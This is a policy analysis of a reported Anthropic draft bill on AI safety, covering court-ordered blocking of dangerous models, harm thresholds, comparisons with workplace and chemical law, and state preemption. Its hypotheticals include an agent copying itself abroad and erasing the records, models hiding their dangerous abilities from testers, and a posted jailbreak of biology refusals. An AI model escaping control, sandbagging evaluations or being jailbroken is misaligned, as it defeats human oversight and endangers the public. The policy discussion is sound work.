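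The government could also do some of the evaluating itself. The framework said a government agency would ideally be able to do all of it and might one day replace private evaluators. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, and the June House draft would have given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast.

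Uncertainty about how to test models is a good reason to keep detailed test procedures out of a statute, but it has less bearing on who should choose the evaluator and who should pay. The Commerce Department could pick an evaluator at random from a list of competent firms, and collect the fees through a common fund, before anyone had settled on the best test methods.

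## When and how could the government stop a dangerous model?

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block a dangerous model, because neither the department nor an evaluator could do so on its own authority. The judge could issue the order only if the danger was very large, imminent and of one of three kinds. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the order could stop a model's release or its use, so it could apply to models that people already rely on.

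### The test for a blocking order

Stanciuc sets out the test from Politico's report. A risk would have to meet all three conditions:

- it is foreseeable and imminent;
- it involves more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people;
- it comes from a biological weapon, a model that escapes its developer's control, or a cyberattack.

"Foreseeable" is the easiest part to satisfy. In law, a harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, and AI companies have warned about all three dangers. Lawmakers who want a stricter standard could require the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, as the proposed version of New York's RAISE Act did. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts that wording with California's standard, which also uses "foreseeable".

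"Imminent" is much harder to satisfy, and the published accounts of the draft do not define it. It could mean that the danger already exists, because anyone who tried could use the model to do the harm today, or that someone is trying and the harm is about to happen. Under the first reading, a model that can teach an amateur to make a pathogen is an imminent danger from the day it is released. Under the second, it becomes one only when somebody sets out to use it for that purpose, and the government may well not find out in time.

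The accounts also give the size of the harm required but not how likely it must be. For example, a 90 percent chance of a cyberattack that kills 60 people in the coming month would mean 54 expected deaths, while a 1 percent chance of an engineered epidemic that kills a million in the same period would mean 10,000. The cyberattack would almost certainly pass the test, but a judge might refuse to call the epidemic imminent, although its expected death toll is about 185 times higher. Congress could avoid this result by accepting a lower probability where the possible harm is larger.

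### Three invented cases

Suppose a company sells access to a model that refuses to discuss dangerous pathogens, and someone posts a reliable way around the refusals. An evaluator's staff, none of them biologists, try the method, and the model guides them through most of the steps for growing a contagious virus. The company needs weeks to fix the weakness. Meanwhile, the police discover that a violent group is using the same method. This danger meets every requirement. Without the police discovery, it would do so only if the judge interpreted "imminent" in the first sense.

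If the model gave the same group the same expert help with a nerve agent instead of a virus, an attack on a subway could kill several hundred people. The danger would be just as close and well above the threshold of 50, but chemical weapons are not on the list, so Commerce could not get a blocking order unless it could fit the facts under one of the other two headings.

In the third case, an agent copies itself from its developer's computers to rented servers abroad and deletes the records of the copying, but has harmed nobody. Escape from a developer's control is on the list, but Commerce would also have to show that a disaster above the threshold was imminent. Nobody knows what the agent will do next, so the petition would probably fail. If Commerce waited until the agent attacked something, an order might come too late, because it would bind the developer and not a copy running on someone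 else's machines. The order could still make the developer stop running other copies of the same model, which is a good reason to want it early.

So the test works best when the danger comes from a known group with a known plan, which the police could also act against, and worst for loss of control, where there may be no clear sign of a catastrophe before it happens.

### Where the numbers come from

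Cimino's statement that Anthropic took its threshold from California is correct about the numbers. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by the same two figures.

A California Assembly analysis from the summer of 2025 describes a version of the bill in which the figure was more than 100 people. By September, the Assembly was describing a version with 50. The reduction fits Mowshowitz's view that such thresholds were always a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher.

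The rest of Anthropic's test does not come from California law. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material" risk. "Material" means roughly that the risk is big enough to matter, whatever its timing, so a danger five years away can be material. California's list of dangers is also longer. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones, and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The nerve agent in the second case would therefore count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 but could not justify a blocking order under Anthropic's draft.

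Two details of California's definition would matter a great deal if the draft copies them. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. If criminals used one model for 80 separate attacks that each did $15 million of damage, the total would be $1.2 billion, but each attack would fall far below the threshold. SB 53 also measures financial harm as damage to property or loss of it, so a court might exclude the income a hospital or factory loses while its computers are down. That lost income is often a large part of the cost of a cyberattack.

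### Planning for a disaster and stopping one

The laws use the same number for different purposes. In SB 53, it determines which disasters a company has to plan for. That law works mainly through disclosure, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill in September 2025, and none of a company's duties depend on proof that a catastrophe is near. A company that thinks a disaster is very unlikely and ten years away still has to explain how it manages the risk.

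If California set its threshold too high, the companies' documents would have some gaps. A company that had to plan for attacks that might kill 51 people would probably notice most attacks that might kill 30, since the tests and safeguards are much the same.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove in court that a particular model was about to cross the threshold before it could act. If the threshold were set too high, a dangerous model would stay in use. A threshold that is sensible for setting safety requirements in advance can be too high for deciding when to intervene. For example, building codes often require extra exits in rooms that hold more than a certain number of people, and 50 is a sensible number for that rule, but firefighters should not have to show that more than 50 people will die before they enter a burning building.

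California's use of these numbers therefore only weakly supports Anthropic's use of them. SB 53 shows that a legislature thought a disaster of this size was worth a report, but it doesn't specify how large a disaster must be before a court may intervene. Cimino argues more persuasively that the threshold would not absolve companies of liability for smaller harms. He also conceded that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds. Mowshowitz thinks recent events have already made them outdated, and gives Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as an example.

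### What Commerce would have to prove

Commerce would start by petitioning a federal court. The News International reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., would make the decision. Sending every case to one city has some merit, because the judges there could build up experience with a very technical subject and the government could not look for a friendlier court elsewhere.

The petition would have to make a detailed case that the model poses a risk, and Hashim writes that this case must be separate from anything an independent evaluator has said. Commerce apparently could not just forward the evaluator's report to the judge, though it could presumably use the report as evidence, as Cimino intended. It would need its own experts to analyze the model and defend their conclusions. If Mowshowitz is right that the evaluator would be the government's only source of information inside the lab,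 those experts would have to build their separate case largely from the same material.

One of the options that Anthropic listed in its June framework was almost the opposite. The agency could not have acted on its own view of a model's risk, but it could have sought a remedy if an evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, whether or not the evaluator called the risk imminent. It could also have sought one if a report was missing, which a judge could quickly verify. The published accounts of the draft mention no blocking order on either ground.

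The judge would then decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. Courts reviewing a government agency's technical decision often ask only whether it was reasonable, and uphold it even if the judge would have decided differently. Suppose Commerce's scientists put the chance of a disaster in the next month at 20 percent, and the developer's scientists put it at 1 percent. Under the draft, the judge would have to work out who was right, not just whether 20 percent was a reasonable reading of the evidence.

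This clause changes less than critics might fear, because a judge hearing an injunction request normally decides the facts anyway and can still find Commerce's scientists more convincing. It matters most when the evidence is evenly balanced. In an ordinary civil case, the side seeking the order has to prove its claim, so a tie would go to the developer. Ties could be common, because honest experts will often disagree about what a new model can do.

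The published accounts do not give the draft's standard of proof, any deadline for Commerce or the court, the length of an order, or the rules for an appeal. If the draft doesn't address these points, the general rules of the federal courts would apply to most of them. Commerce would normally have to show that an imminent risk more likely than not exists, which is easier than proving that a catastrophe will probably happen. The developer could appeal an injunction right away and ask the higher court to suspend it during the appeal. In an emergency, the judge could issue a temporary restraining order to preserve the existing situation until a proper hearing. If the judge issues the order without notifying the developer first, it normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period.

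Cimino said Anthropic wants courts to be able to act quickly, so the draft may have its own emergency procedure, but he did not describe one.

### From a finding to an order

A hypothetical timeline shows how much these gaps matter. In it, the evaluator finds that a model already in public use can help a novice make a biological weapon.

| Date | Step | Known deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | The evaluator's tests reveal the danger | None for finishing the assessment |
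| 23 June | The evaluator completes its assessment | The 72 hours begin |
| 26 June | The evaluator reports to Commerce | 72 hours from completion |
| 14 July | Commerce files its petition, with its own detailed case | None known |
| 28 July | The judge holds a hearing | None known |
| 4 August | The judge issues a blocking order | None known |
| 6 August | The developer appeals and asks for a suspension of the order | None known for the higher court's answer |

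The order comes 60 days after the finding. The only known deadline within that period is three days for sending off a finished report, which is the quickest step. People could use the model throughout the 60 days unless the developer withdrew it voluntarily. The law is meant for developers that would not do so, though many would, if only because of what a jury might think later.

The same steps could go much faster. If Commerce had its experts ready, filed on 27 June and asked for a temporary restraining order, the judge could stop the model that day, 22 days after the finding. If the evaluator also called Commerce on 5 June, before finishing its assessment, the process might take two or three days. The published accounts don't rule this out. But the evaluator, Commerce and the judge would all have to choose to hurry, and Commerce might have political reasons not to.

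Commerce's preparation is the step most likely to drag on. The department must make a detailed case to a judge who will not defer to it, and a failed petition would be embarrassing and might make the next one harder. Careful lawyers would therefore take an extra week, perhaps more. A higher burden of proof leads to slower petitions as well as fewer of them.

### The balancing clause

Even a petition that met the whole test might fail. Hashim quotes a clause requiring the court to "consider the harm" the order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the judge is not also required to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

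The usual test for a preliminary injunction strengthens Calvin's point. To get one from a federal judge, the side asking for it usually has to show that it will probably win the case, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order is in the public interest. Judges therefore normally consider the harm of doing nothing, but the clause Hashim quotes mentions only the harm of acting.

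A judge would reach the balancing clause only after finding an imminent risk to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. That risk is the harm of leaving the model in use, so the judge would already have considered it and would be unlikely to ignore it.

This answer is only partly convincing, because the threshold is a yes-or-no test that a danger to 60 people and a danger to 60 million would both meet. The judge would then turn to the costs of an order, which the developer could state to the nearest million dollars, but the clause would not direct the judge to weigh how far the danger exceeded the threshold. The developer's lawyers would also argue that Congress listed what it wanted the court to consider and deliberately left out the rest. That argument might fail, but the bill should not give them grounds to make it.

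The clause also works only in the developer's favor. Unless a judge found imminent danger, they would have to refuse the order whatever the balance of harms. Even if they did find it, they could still refuse because stopping the model would do too much harm.

Still, it makes sense to require judges to consider the harm a shutdown could do, because hospitals, banks and the people who defend computer networks may depend on a model, and losing it suddenly could hurt them badly. A judge who considered this might order the company to close the model to new customers, or switch off its help with biology, and leave the rest running. Congress could keep this requirement and meet Calvin's objection by also requiring the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use, including how many people it might affect and whether anyone could undo it.

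### Workplace dangers

Cimino defended the procedure by saying he wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, in a way "akin to how urgent occupational safety or chemical risk can be addressed today". American workplace law does have a procedure of this kind, though the two differ.

The procedure is section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Suppose an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) finds people working in a deep, unsupported trench with rain on the way. The inspector cannot close the site, but under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings* (2022), the Secretary of Labor can petition a federal district court to restrain any condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" immediately or before ordinary enforcement could remove the danger. The judge can then order the employer to fix the trench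 and keep everyone out except those making it safe. OSHA's published text of the section also lets workers stay if they are needed to keep a continuous process going or to shut it down safely.

According to PolicyRisk's *Injunction proceedings*, a judge can grant the government a temporary restraining order that lasts at most five days without first notifying the employer. In the timeline above, the judge would issue the order on 27 June and hold a hearing by 2 July.

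Cimino is right that courts can act fast, and that Congress has sent some urgent dangers to a judge when it could have let the agency act alone. But section 13 is considerably easier to use than the procedure in Anthropic's draft, as the press has described it.

The most obvious difference is that a danger to one worker is enough under section 13, while the draft requires more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The workplace law also treats a danger as "imminent" if the harm could come before the normal process would prevent it. If ordinary enforcement takes six months, a danger three months away is imminent. A similar definition would remove much of the uncertainty in the draft. Section 13 also doesn't direct the judge to consider what the order would cost the employer, although its exception for continuous processes shows that Congress had thought about the problem.

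Under the U.S. Code's *Injunction proceedings*, an employee who may be injured can also sue the Secretary of Labor for arbitrarily failing to seek an order, and a court can compel the Secretary to seek one. The published accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no such right. If Commerce received an evaluator's warning and did nothing, perhaps because the developer had friends in the administration, it is not clear that anyone could make the department go to court.

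Anthropic has a good reason to set a higher bar for stopping a major model than for stopping work in a trench. Stopping the trench work delays a builder by a few days, while stopping the model could disrupt the work of millions of people. A judge can assess a trench from a photograph and a weather forecast, but assessing a model is much harder when two teams of scientists disagree about its abilities. That difficulty is a reason to give the experts' judgment more weight, yet under the draft the judge would give it no particular weight.

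### Chemical dangers

Cimino did not name the chemical law he had in mind. The closest match is section 7 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency ask a federal court to seize an imminently hazardous chemical or to restrict the companies that make and sell it. The act defines such a chemical as one that presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of serious or widespread injury, "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors".

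A judge may still consider costs when choosing the remedy, and Anthropic's balancing clause would also apply at that stage. But the chemical law sets no minimum number of victims, and it defines "imminent" in the same practical way as the workplace law, to mean that the injury is likely to happen before the agency could finish making a rule against it. Cimino's two examples support a fast hearing before a judge, but not a threshold of 50 casualties.

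### Stopping first and arguing later

Mowshowitz rejects the comparison for a different reason. He argues that workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers, whose harms can sensibly be weighed against the benefits. A frontier model might do something irreversible, such as permanently taking control out of human hands. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards. He adds that section 13, which allows an order without notice, already does much the same thing "with a fig leaf".

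Under American law, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out immediately, with no judge involved, and the mine's operator can challenge the order afterwards. Congress evidently thought a court might act too slowly to protect miners from dangers such as a gas buildup.

Whether this would be wise for AI depends on the size of the disaster as well as the speed. A model that earns its developer $25 billion a year brings in about $68 million a day, so a mistaken five-day shutdown would cost the company about $340 million. If the feared disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the draft's threshold, the shutdown is worth it only if the chance of the disaster in those five days is more than about 34 percent. For a $100 billion disaster, a chance of about 0.34 percent is enough. Counting users' losses would raise both figures. Anthropic's caution is easier to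 defend for dangers near the threshold than for the much larger disasters Mowshowitz is thinking of, where almost any real probability would justify five days without the model.

The case for stopping a model before a judge rules is strongest when a company is about to publish the model's weights for anyone to download. A judge can still stop a model on the developer's own servers on day 60, but can do very little 60 days after the weights are published, because the copies are out of reach.

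### Protection from abuse

Cimino said that the power to halt models is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. The Trump administration had already used export controls, on 12 June 2026, to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. The step was unprecedented, and LawAI writes that it amounted in practice to an order to withdraw the model from the public.

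Hashim thinks a capricious executive branch had targeted Anthropic, and that the company wrote the draft mainly to protect itself. Mowshowitz agrees that the Fable 5 decision was terrible and ad hoc, and thinks it permanently damaged relations with allies and the reputation of American technology. But he takes it as proof that the government will stop a model first and argue later, with or without a formal procedure. He thinks it would be better to give the government one that lets the company quickly challenge the decision in court.

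Anthropic's wariness also seems to predate the draft. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...* relays a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the senators' AI bill on hold, and that the company objected, among other things, to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power. The report relies on unnamed sources and does not explain what "ongoing" meant. Still, the reported objection is consistent with the draft, which would require Commerce to make its whole case to a judge each time.

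One option in Anthropic's own framework would meet much of both concerns. For imminent catastrophic risks, the company had suggested that the agency might impose a provisional remedy, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The government could stop the model the same day, and a company that had done nothing wrong would get it back within, say, a week. The framework also proposed that the agency hold all models of equivalent ability to the same standards, so that an administration could not single out a developer it disliked.

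Officials could still use such a power to coerce companies, a risk Mowshowitz says he takes seriously. They could win major concessions from a company just by mentioning that they can switch off its main product for a week. If the company gives in, there is no order for a judge to review. The best argument for Anthropic's requirement that Commerce first convince a court is that it makes such threats much less frightening. But the requirement also slows the government down when the danger is real.

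## Which state laws would the bill override, and could its rules be tightened later?

The draft would override state laws on public risk disclosure, third-party evaluation and critical incident reporting, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Politico. States would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights, according to Stanciuc. Rijo adds privacy, consumer protection and the ways companies use AI, and Cimino also mentions whistleblower laws and the common law on liability.

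The clause would override state rules on how developers check for catastrophic danger, but not state laws on most other harms from AI products. Illinois could still punish an employer whose hiring software rejected applicants because of their race, and California could still make rules for chatbots that talk to children. But neither state could require the developer of the underlying model to publish the results of its tests for bioweapon risk. A related clause would stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

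### Doubtful cases

Some state laws will fall near the edge of these subjects, and Cimino said that the draft's language favors the states in ambiguous cases. Without such language, courts might not resolve the ambiguity in a state's favor. Judges used to presume that Congress did not mean to override state law, but in 2016 the Supreme Court declined to apply that presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause.

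Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft would preempt California's law requiring AI companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to Trahan's office, as cited in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Under Anthropic's draft, California would have a good argument for keeping the law, because a description of training data is not obviously a disclosure of risk, and a judge who was unsure would have to side with the state.

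The instruction doesn't protect state laws where the bill's text is clear. A state law requiring outside evaluations of frontier models is a law about third-party evaluation, so the bill would override it even if a court sympathized with the states. Most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require falls squarely within the three subjects. Anthropic has since called its preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

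### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table lists those duties and what would happen to them under the draft.

| What SB 53 requires | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year | A federal safety framework replaces it |
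| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | A federal transparency report replaces it |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if one threatens imminent death or serious injury | Reports to Commerce replace it, with a deadline of some days |
| Send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | Doubtful, because this summary goes to officials and not to the public |
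| Protect whistleblowers | California's rules stay |

It is also unclear whether the bill would override the duty to follow the framework. California could argue that following a framework is not disclosure, so the state may still punish a company that violates its own. The company would reply that the framework exists only because of a disclosure rule that Congress has overridden. A court would have to settle the question, and it might well agree with California.

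Californians would gain something if the federal bill replaced SB 53. Its computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, so it would cover some models that SB 53 does not. It would also require outside evaluation, whereas SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

The clearest loss would be enforcement by the states. California's attorney general can now seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, regardless of the federal government's view of the company. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could act against a developer that published a misleading safety framework. If it chose not to, no state could enforce the disclosure rules in its place.

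### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act puts no duties on developers until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. If Congress had passed Anthropic's draft at once, much of the act would never have taken effect.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, describe their new models and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The draft bill has a federal version of each duty and would add the whistleblower protections that New York left out.

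New York would lose more because it would lose its regulator. The act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce the law and issue rules under it. Within the limits of the act, that office could respond to a new kind of danger without waiting for the legislature. Commerce would take over the reports but would not get the same power to make rules.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul's changes removed that ban. New York could have revisited it later, when models were more dangerous or the politics had changed, but Anthropic's draft would have made that much harder.

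### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before the House discussion draft came out in June. Like the California and New York laws, it requires safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. It also requires outside audits, and Terms.Law (2026), a site run by a California technology lawyer, calls it "the Illinois audit law".

The draft would replace Illinois's annual audits with evaluations every 180 days. More frequent reviews are better if the evaluators are careful, but Illinois would have no say over who they were. The state might also give up an audit it could improve for one that only Congress could, because Commerce could not set standards for evaluators.

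### Laws the states have not passed yet

The clause would also apply to future state laws, which were about to get stricter. In Massachusetts, for example, a Senate proposal would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic's draft would require an evaluation about every six months, so a model released just after one could wait about two months longer for the next.

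Anthropic took the opposite side from Google and OpenAI on the Massachusetts proposal. Terms.Law calls the company's approach a ratchet because it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, then backed stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations had told Politico that the company hoped states would keep passing ever-stronger laws and so raise the standard nationwide.

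This strategy is hard to reconcile with the draft. If Massachusetts had passed its bill in the summer and Congress had passed Anthropic's text in the autumn, the federal law would have overridden a stricter rule that Anthropic had supported. Raising state standards and then replacing them with a federal law is defensible if the aim is to get Congress to adopt the highest of them. But the federal law should then be at least as strict as the strictest state proposal the company backed, and the draft was less strict on the frequency of evaluations.

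California was also considering a "kill switch" for frontier AI. Rijo links to an earlier article about an executive order in which Governor Gavin Newsom set a 16 November deadline for a study of the idea. Cimino later said a lab's ability to shut down a model was one area where states should keep an important role.

### Why Commerce could not tighten the rules

When Congress passes a safety law, it usually states a general duty and lets an agency fill in the details. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from companies and the public, and then issues a final rule, which a court can strike down if the agency has exceeded its powers. This often takes a year or more, but the agency can repeat the process whenever the technology changes.

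Anthropic's draft would not give Commerce this power over the evaluators or, according to Hashim, over what counts as a safe model. Judges would therefore begin each petition to block a model with no official safety standard to apply.

Suppose that in 2028 researchers find that new models often recognize when they are being tested and hide their most dangerous abilities. The researchers develop a way to detect this, but it adds $2 million to the cost of an evaluation. Conscientious evaluators adopt it, while others skip it to keep their prices low. An agency with ordinary regulatory powers could require the new method by the end of 2029. Under the draft, Commerce could only recommend it, and an evaluator that ignored the recommendation could stay on the register. Massachusetts could not require it either, because the bill would bar states from regulating third-party evaluation.

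That leaves Congress to tighten the rules. A new act needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Developers who were comfortable with the existing rules would need to block it at only one of these points.

Chemical regulation is a discouraging precedent for tightening the rules later. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency restrict dangerous chemicals, but set such demanding conditions that in 1991 a court threw out most of the agency's asbestos ban. Congress did not fix the act until 2016. In the meantime, California, Maine, Washington and other states passed their own chemical laws. Anthropic's draft would not let states fill a similar gap on any of the three subjects.

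Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, objected to the draft's combination of rigid federal rules and preemption. In a remark that Hashim quotes, she argued that if Congress is going to preempt many state safety laws, it should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". Her objection applies even if the draft's rules are excellent, because rules that suit the models of 2026 may be poor ones for the models of 2029, and somebody has to be able to change them. The combination would do less damage if states could add to the federal law or a federal agency could keep its rules up to date.

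Anthropic had less excuse for this than most companies would, because its argument for starting with light enforcement depended on someone being able to tighten it later.

### Two defenses of fixed rules

One argument for limiting an agency's power to change safety rules is that an agency that can tighten them can usually loosen them too, and a new administration might do so within months of taking office. It could also write a rule aimed at one company it disfavored. Anthropic had a concrete reason to worry about this because it had just been through the export controls on Fable 5.

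But Congress could deal with it more precisely by letting Commerce add to the statute's requirements but not subtract from them, and by holding all models of similar ability to the same rules, as the June framework proposed. A president hostile to regulation would still have to keep the statutory minimum, as under the draft, and one who took the risks seriously could do more.

Courts could also raise standards. The draft preserves common-law liability, so a victim could still argue that a developer was negligent, and judges can find negligence even where no regulation was broken. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, partly because the tugboats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No law required radios, and most tug owners did not supply them. A court might reason the same way about a developer that skipped a well-known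 safety test.

This would help, though less than a rule would. The tugboat case came to court only after the barges had sunk. A developer might also overestimate or underestimate what a jury would later expect, with no useful warning from the law beforehand.

### One model, fifty legislatures

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made the usual argument for national rules in his own draft statute. He wrote in its proposed findings that a "proliferating patchwork" of state and local rules burdens interstate commerce, fragments safety practices and hurts startups in particular. He was most concerned about rules on how developers design, train, evaluate and release models. Like Anthropic's draft, his would let states keep their authority over the uses of AI and over general laws, such as contract and consumer protection law.

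There is a sound reason for overriding state laws. A company trains a model once and offers it in every state. It can't sensibly run one set of bioweapon tests for customers in Albany and another for customers in Chicago, so the strictest state in effect decides for everyone. A voter in Ohio lives with what the California legislature decides but has no say in it. A catastrophe would also cross state borders, so preventing one is a natural job for the national government.

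For now, complying with several state laws is less of a burden than the word "patchwork" suggests. CSIS found that the California, New York and Illinois measures, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, share core priorities. A developer that must report within 72 hours in New York and usually within 15 days in California can write one report in three days and send it to both states. Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The federal rules would cover only about five companies, and no struggling startups are among them.

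The burden would grow if 20 states passed their own laws, and those laws could conflict if one state required companies to publish details that another required them to keep secret. Congress could prevent this with a narrower clause that lets a single federal report satisfy every state's reporting law but leaves states free to require stricter testing.

### Votes for and against preemption

Cimino's other argument was that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a law that constrains neither state nor federal regulation. If their votes are needed, the choice may be between a federal law with some preemption and no federal law. This is a serious argument because state laws can't give the whole country a regulator, and no state has the federal government's access to intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model.

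But preemption also loses votes. Democrats have rejected some proposals because they feared for the laws of California, Illinois and New York, according to Bot Mutiny. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", and the Washington Examiner notes that activists on both left and right have wanted far-reaching state rules. A broad clause therefore doesn't guarantee a majority. Putting preemption in the opening text also weakens a negotiator's position, because the members who want it then have no reason to offer stronger safety rules in return.

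Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who criticized the draft's evaluators, had been writing about this trade for a year. In November 2025, congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. In *AI Federalism*, Bullock (2025) argued that dividing authority between the states and Washington is too complex to settle all at once. Obernolte and Trahan published their discussion draft the following June. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because its preemption was so sweeping.

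That House draft would probably have overridden the same state laws as Anthropic's. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three of the frontier laws. But Roll Call reported that the House draft's preemption would have lasted only three years. If Congress did nothing by then, the states would get their powers back, which would give companies a reason to ask for a new federal law. The published accounts of Anthropic's draft mention no expiry date, and without one the existing rules would continue if Congress did nothing.

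### Nuclear plants and medical devices

Cimino pointed out that preemption is common in the American system, citing the Atomic Energy Act and the rules for high-risk medical devices. He also said that in AI safety it should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". Both examples involve federal control of a dangerous technology, but considerably more of it than Anthropic proposed.

States may not regulate the radiation safety of a nuclear power plant. In exchange, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every commercial reactor before it runs, writes detailed safety rules, keeps inspectors at the plants and can order a plant to shut down. States keep some important powers. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new reactors on economic grounds, and the next year it let stand a jury's award of punitive damages against a company whose plutonium had contaminated a worker.

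Medical devices are an even better test, because courts have had to decide how much federal scrutiny justifies preemption. In 1996 the Supreme Court let an injured patient sue under state law over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared only because it was similar to one already on the market. That kind of review took about 20 hours. In 2008 the Court blocked a patient's claims over a heart catheter that had gone through the full approval process, which took about 1,200 hours on average. It did so because the agency had examined the catheter's safety in detail and state law could not impose different requirements.

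Under Anthropic's draft, no government agency would approve a model before its release or be able to set a safety standard for it. In this respect, models would be closer to the pacemaker than to the catheter. The draft would leave states more power than device law does in one way, because it would not override common-law claims. But it would give the federal government exclusive control over evaluation and disclosure without the licensing or rulemaking that accompanied such control in Cimino's two examples.

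### Was it a very strong federal standard?

Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes "a very strong federal standard". In June, the company made its own framework the benchmark for a strong enough standard (Quartz, 2026).

The draft compares fairly well with the state laws of October 2026. It would require outside evaluations nationwide, cover smaller models than SB 53 does, and let a federal court suspend a model, for an initial 45 days according to Rijo. Cimino wanted a national policy "generally stronger and broader" than individual state provisions could achieve. The draft does seem broader, and it is defensible to call it stronger than the California and New York laws.

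The draft compares badly with the June framework, the standard Anthropic chose for itself. It dropped the standards for evaluators and, according to press descriptions, would not let a court block a model merely because a report was missing. Without these major parts of the framework, the bill cannot be as rigorous, so Mowshowitz was right on this point.

State law as it stood in October is also too low a standard for a clause with no known expiry date, because the states would be giving up any laws they might pass in 2027 and 2028 too. Massachusetts was already considering more frequent evaluations. To meet its own condition, Anthropic would have had to let Commerce license evaluators and raise safety standards over time, or let the states keep doing so, as Amodei later proposed with a federal floor.

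## Is the draft weaker than current law and than the FRONTIER Act?

Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, and wrote that it arguably makes a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. The first claim is right about evaluators and about stopping models, though the draft is stricter than the House bill on several other points. The second claim is right about the states' power to stop a model but doubtful about the federal government's.

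### What can stop a model today

Congress has never passed a law for stopping dangerous AI models, so an official who wanted to stop one in late 2026 would have to use a law written for something else.

California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't set out a procedure for suspending a model. California's SB 53 is enforced through fines, and New York removed the RAISE Act's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models before the bill became law.

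A state attorney general would do better with general law. In most states, the attorney general can ask a court to end a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably endangers the community's health or safety. California's unfair competition law also allows injunctions against unlawful business practices. An attorney general who learned that a model was giving customers instructions for making nerve gas could sue on these grounds without showing that more than 50 people were about to be hurt. But nobody knows how a judge would rule. The company would probably argue that the First Amendment protects the model's answers, and that one state should not decide what the whole country may use.

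In an order of 11 December 2025, the White House also directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered inconsistent with federal policy, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Axios' *AI+ Government* expected the frontier safety laws of California and New York to be among the first targets. The order cannot repeal a state law, so the department would still have to win in court.

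At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission can ask a judge to stop unfair or deceptive practices. In a 2021 settlement, it made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete facial recognition models trained on its users' pictures. That case concerned privacy, and consumer protection law isn't well suited to bioweapon risks. President Trump also created a system of federal reviews for new frontier models a few days before the House discussion draft came out in June, but Roll Call describes the reviews as voluntary.

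### Fable 5

Export control is the federal power that has taken a frontier model away from the public. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. The administration gave no public explanation, according to the Cato Institute. LawAI writes that a vulnerability in Fable motivated the decision, and that people disagreed about how serious the vulnerability was.

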